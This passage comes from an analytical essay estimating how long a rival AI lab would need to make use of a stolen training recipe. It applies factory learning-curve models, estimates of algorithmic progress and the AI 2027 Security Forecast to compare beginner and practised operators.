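The learning rate determines how much a shortage of experience raises costs. If the rival has half the incumbent's stock of experience, its costs are 25 percent higher than the incumbent's at a learning rate of 20 percent, and 67 percent higher at 40 percent. At the 36 percent that Benkard estimated together with his λ of 0.96, they are 56 percent higher.

If higher costs mean proportionally slower progress on the same hardware, a rival whose costs are 25 percent higher would take 3.75 months to finish a three-month run. This conversion from cost to time is the weakest step in the calculation, because the factory studies mostly measured hours of labour, and a company can often make up for slow workers by hiring more of them.

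The rival also keeps learning while the job runs. Its speed, as a share of the incumbent's, is

speed = share^b

where b is the exponent of the learning curve, about 0.64 at a learning rate of 36 percent. A complete beginner with Benkard's parameters works at 13 percent of the incumbent's speed after one month and 37 percent after six. Adding up its progress month by month shows that it finishes the three-month run after 9.7 months. The delay is therefore 6.7 months.

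By then the rival has only about a third of the incumbent's experience. It would need 56 months to reach 90 percent, but it can use the recipe before it catches up. If it first practised for 17 months to reach half the incumbent's experience, the run would take only 4.4 months, but the rival would finish almost a year later than if it had started at once. Practising on a smaller cluster while the large one is being built adds no delay.

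The rival's inexperience would still slow later runs. A second three-month run straight after the first would take it about 5.4 months. If the rival can practise only half as much as the incumbent, the handicap is permanent, and each three-month run would take it at least 4.7 months.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the beginner's delay of 6.7 months and changes one input at a time.

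| Change from the basic case | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| The theft conveys a quarter of the incumbent's stock | 3.1 |
| The theft conveys half of it | 1.4 |
| The rival practises twice as much as the incumbent | 4.3 |
| The rival practises half as much | 9.9 |
| The rival practises a tenth as much | 22.6 |
| Learning rate of 20 percent | 3.3 |
| Learning rate of 40 percent | 7.6 |
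| λ of 0.75 | 2.0 |
| λ of 0.98 | 9.5 |
| The run takes the incumbent six months | 9.1 |

The rows that change only the learning rate or only λ show how sensitive the result is to each parameter. They are not competing estimates, because they combine values that no study found together. For example, Lockheed's learning rate with the shipyards' λ of 0.75 gives a delay of two months, less than a third of the delay from Lockheed's own learning rate and λ.

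Estimates of the delay agree much more closely when λ and the learning rate come from the same version of a model. Benkard reports several other versions of his estimate, with λ between 0.946 and 0.954 and learning rates from 36 to 39 percent. Both numbers changed when he changed his assumptions, for instance by allowing for the price of oil, but each pair gives a delay of between six and seven months.

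The calculation is slightly different for a study that found no forgetting, because the incumbent's stock of experience would never level off. If the incumbent has practised for two years and nobody forgets anything, the delay is 3.4 months at the traditional learning rate of 20 percent. It is 2.2 months at the 14 percent that Lafond and colleagues estimated for wartime labour after allowing for progress over time. Used consistently, the factory studies therefore imply a beginner's delay of roughly two to seven months on a three-month run.

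How much of the incumbent's operating experience the theft conveys and how fast the rival practises could change the estimate more than that, and nobody has measured either. The theft might convey almost none of that experience if it yields only a page of settings, or more than half if it yields years of code and incident logs. Epoch AI describes Chinese and open-model developers as having roughly a tenth of the computing power of the leading companies. If experience grows in proportion to computing power, such a developer practises a tenth as much, and a beginner in that position would be delayed by nearly two years. This figure assumes that the beginner has a cluster as good as the incumbent's for this one run, while the incumbent has the equivalent of ten such clusters in use. Any slowdown from having fewer chips for the run would add to the delay.

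More precise studies of aircraft factories would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. A defender would learn more by checking how much of its operators' knowledge a thief could find in its files.

### How fast a recipe ages

A recipe is valuable because it needs less computing than the rival's own methods do for the same result. The rival's methods improve too, with or without the theft. If the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, a recipe that starts with an advantage of A keeps some advantage for

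months = 12 × log A ÷ log g

Estimates of g vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares three that imply the necessary computing halves every six to eight months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates threefold a year indirectly, by tracking the fall in the price of running open models on benchmarks and removing the part that came from cheaper hardware.

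More recent work on training suggests a faster pace. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess includes post-training, which the older estimates mostly miss, but he says it could easily change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates about tenfold, by comparing earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. But the individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

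The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI. It measures how quickly developers learn to match a capability that somebody has already reached, which seems to fit a rival's situation. However, a commenter on LessWrong objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily be more efficient than those two. A thief would presumably steal a better recipe, which would be harder to overtake.

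The table assumes a recipe that needs a quarter as much computing as the rival's own methods. It compares a practised operator, who finishes the run in three months, with the beginner, who takes 9.7 months.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Months until the advantage is gone | Months left when the practised operator finishes | Months left when the beginner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 24 | 21 | 14.3 |
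| Threefold | 15.1 | 12.1 | 5.5 |
| Tenfold | 7.2 | 4.2 | None |
| Fiftyfold | 4.3 | 1.3 | None |

If the rival's own methods improve threefold a year, inexperience removes over half of the benefit it would otherwise have had. If they improve tenfold a year, the rival finishes two and a half months after its own methods would have matched the stolen ones. A delay of well under a year can therefore make a theft pointless, if Ho's best guess is right and the rival can improve its own methods that fast.

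The second condition is doubtful. Ho thinks that most of the measured progress may come from better training data, and a rival doesn't get better data just because time passes. A stolen recipe would stay useful for longer to a rival that can't keep up with the field by itself. But a thief without equally good data might start with much less than a fourfold advantage.

The estimate also depends on the rival's scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), improved methods save much more computing on large training runs than on small ones. An earlier study had put the efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. The paper suggests that for models trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. A rival with a modest cluster may therefore gain less from a recipe written for a huge one, and it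 should hesitate to use any single ageing rate. Epoch AI warns that the paper's experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and that its larger figures are extrapolations. The biggest training runs now use more than 10^26 operations.

Averages also hide differences between recipes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay uniquely valuable for years. If AI systems speed up research, all of these lifetimes shrink. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists one early sign of such a speedup from July 2026. On about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter, contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool merged code that would have taken very high effort, up from about 2 percent a year earlier.

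### The thefts in the AI 2027 scenario

*Security Forecast*, the supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, is one of the few attempts to quantify this kind of theft. Dean makes no allowance in it for operating experience, so the forecast isn't evidence for or against a delay, but it shows how such a delay could change a scenario.

He counts algorithmic secrets as stolen if a spy takes one kilobyte, or about 170 words of English, of the most useful ten kilobytes that a company produced in the past month. He thinks a fairly amateur attempt, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, might be enough to get important secrets.

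A kilobyte is too small to hold years of incident logs, so such a theft would include almost no operating experience.

In the forecast, the leading US company has about five employees leaking secrets to China at the end of 2024 and 20 at the end of 2026. Dean bases the starting rate on the number of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. The leading Chinese company still stays about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the best US model. Dean does not attribute this lag to the difficulty of using stolen methods, and a shortage of chips would explain it just as well.

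Stealing weights avoids the problem, because someone else has already done the training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen method can be used in many future models.

Suppose the Chinese company in the scenario had instead stolen a complete recipe for the best US model when it was six months from matching that model on its own. With the incumbent's operating skill, it would finish a training run in three months, saving three months. With half the incumbent's experience, it would finish in 4.4 months, saving about a month and a half. A beginner would need 9.7 months, longer than it would take without the recipe. But a company only six months behind the leader can hardly be a beginner, so the middle case is the most realistic.

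Later in the scenario, Dean assumes that AI makes research at the leading US company five times as fast by April 2027 and 25 times as fast by August. If the rest of the field sped up equally, a recipe that would normally stay useful for 15 months would last three months at April's pace and 18 days at August's. Unless training runs also became much shorter, even a practised thief could not finish one before the recipe went out of date.

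### Why factory figures may not transfer

The illustration probably exaggerates how badly a beginner would run the hardware. In it, the rival works at 13 percent of the incumbent's speed after one month. But at the rate Alibaba was losing time before it improved its fault-finding, a three-month run would have taken only about 40 days longer. Alibaba was not a complete beginner, and its figures leave out false starts, but they suggest that wasted machine time alone would not delay a rival by six months.

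The timeline of xAI supports the same conclusion. If its first large training run on Colossus itself needed three months, inexperience added at most about two and a half more. With Benkard's Lockheed parameters, this would mean that xAI's staff arrived with roughly a third or more of an incumbent's experience. They may well have, since several came from leading laboratories, but it may also be that those parameters are too pessimistic for AI.

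Aircraft makers also avoid changing a process once production is under way, because they believe even an improvement can disrupt workers' routines and set productivity back. Benkard thinks this stability is one reason his equation fits Lockheed so well. It might fit an AI laboratory's records poorly, because the engineers there keep changing their code.

A laboratory can raise λ by turning more of its fixes into code, but doing so may give up much of its protection against theft. A higher λ lengthens the rival's delay in the calculation, but a thief can copy the code, so the theft would also convey a larger share of the laboratory's experience. If λ rose from 0.96 to 0.98 and the theft still conveyed nothing, the delay would grow from 6.7 months to 9.5. If the extra code meant that the theft conveyed half of the laboratory's experience, the delay would instead fall to 1.6 months.

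All of these objections suggest a shorter delay than the basic case, but a failed training run could make it much longer. Learning curves are smooth partly because building an aircraft involves thousands of separate tasks, so good and bad luck mostly cancel out. When Benkard changed his model so that workers learned from a task only some of the time, the results were almost the same. A laboratory with one large training run, which a few decisions could ruin, doesn't get this averaging.

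As a hypothetical example, suppose a beginner has a one in three chance of spoiling a three-month run and finding out only at the end, while a veteran has a one in ten chance. If both keep trying until they succeed, the beginner loses only about 1.2 months more on average. But one beginner in nine would spoil at least two runs and lose six months or more, compared with one veteran in a hundred. A beginner that could afford the cluster for only one attempt would have a one in three chance of getting no model.
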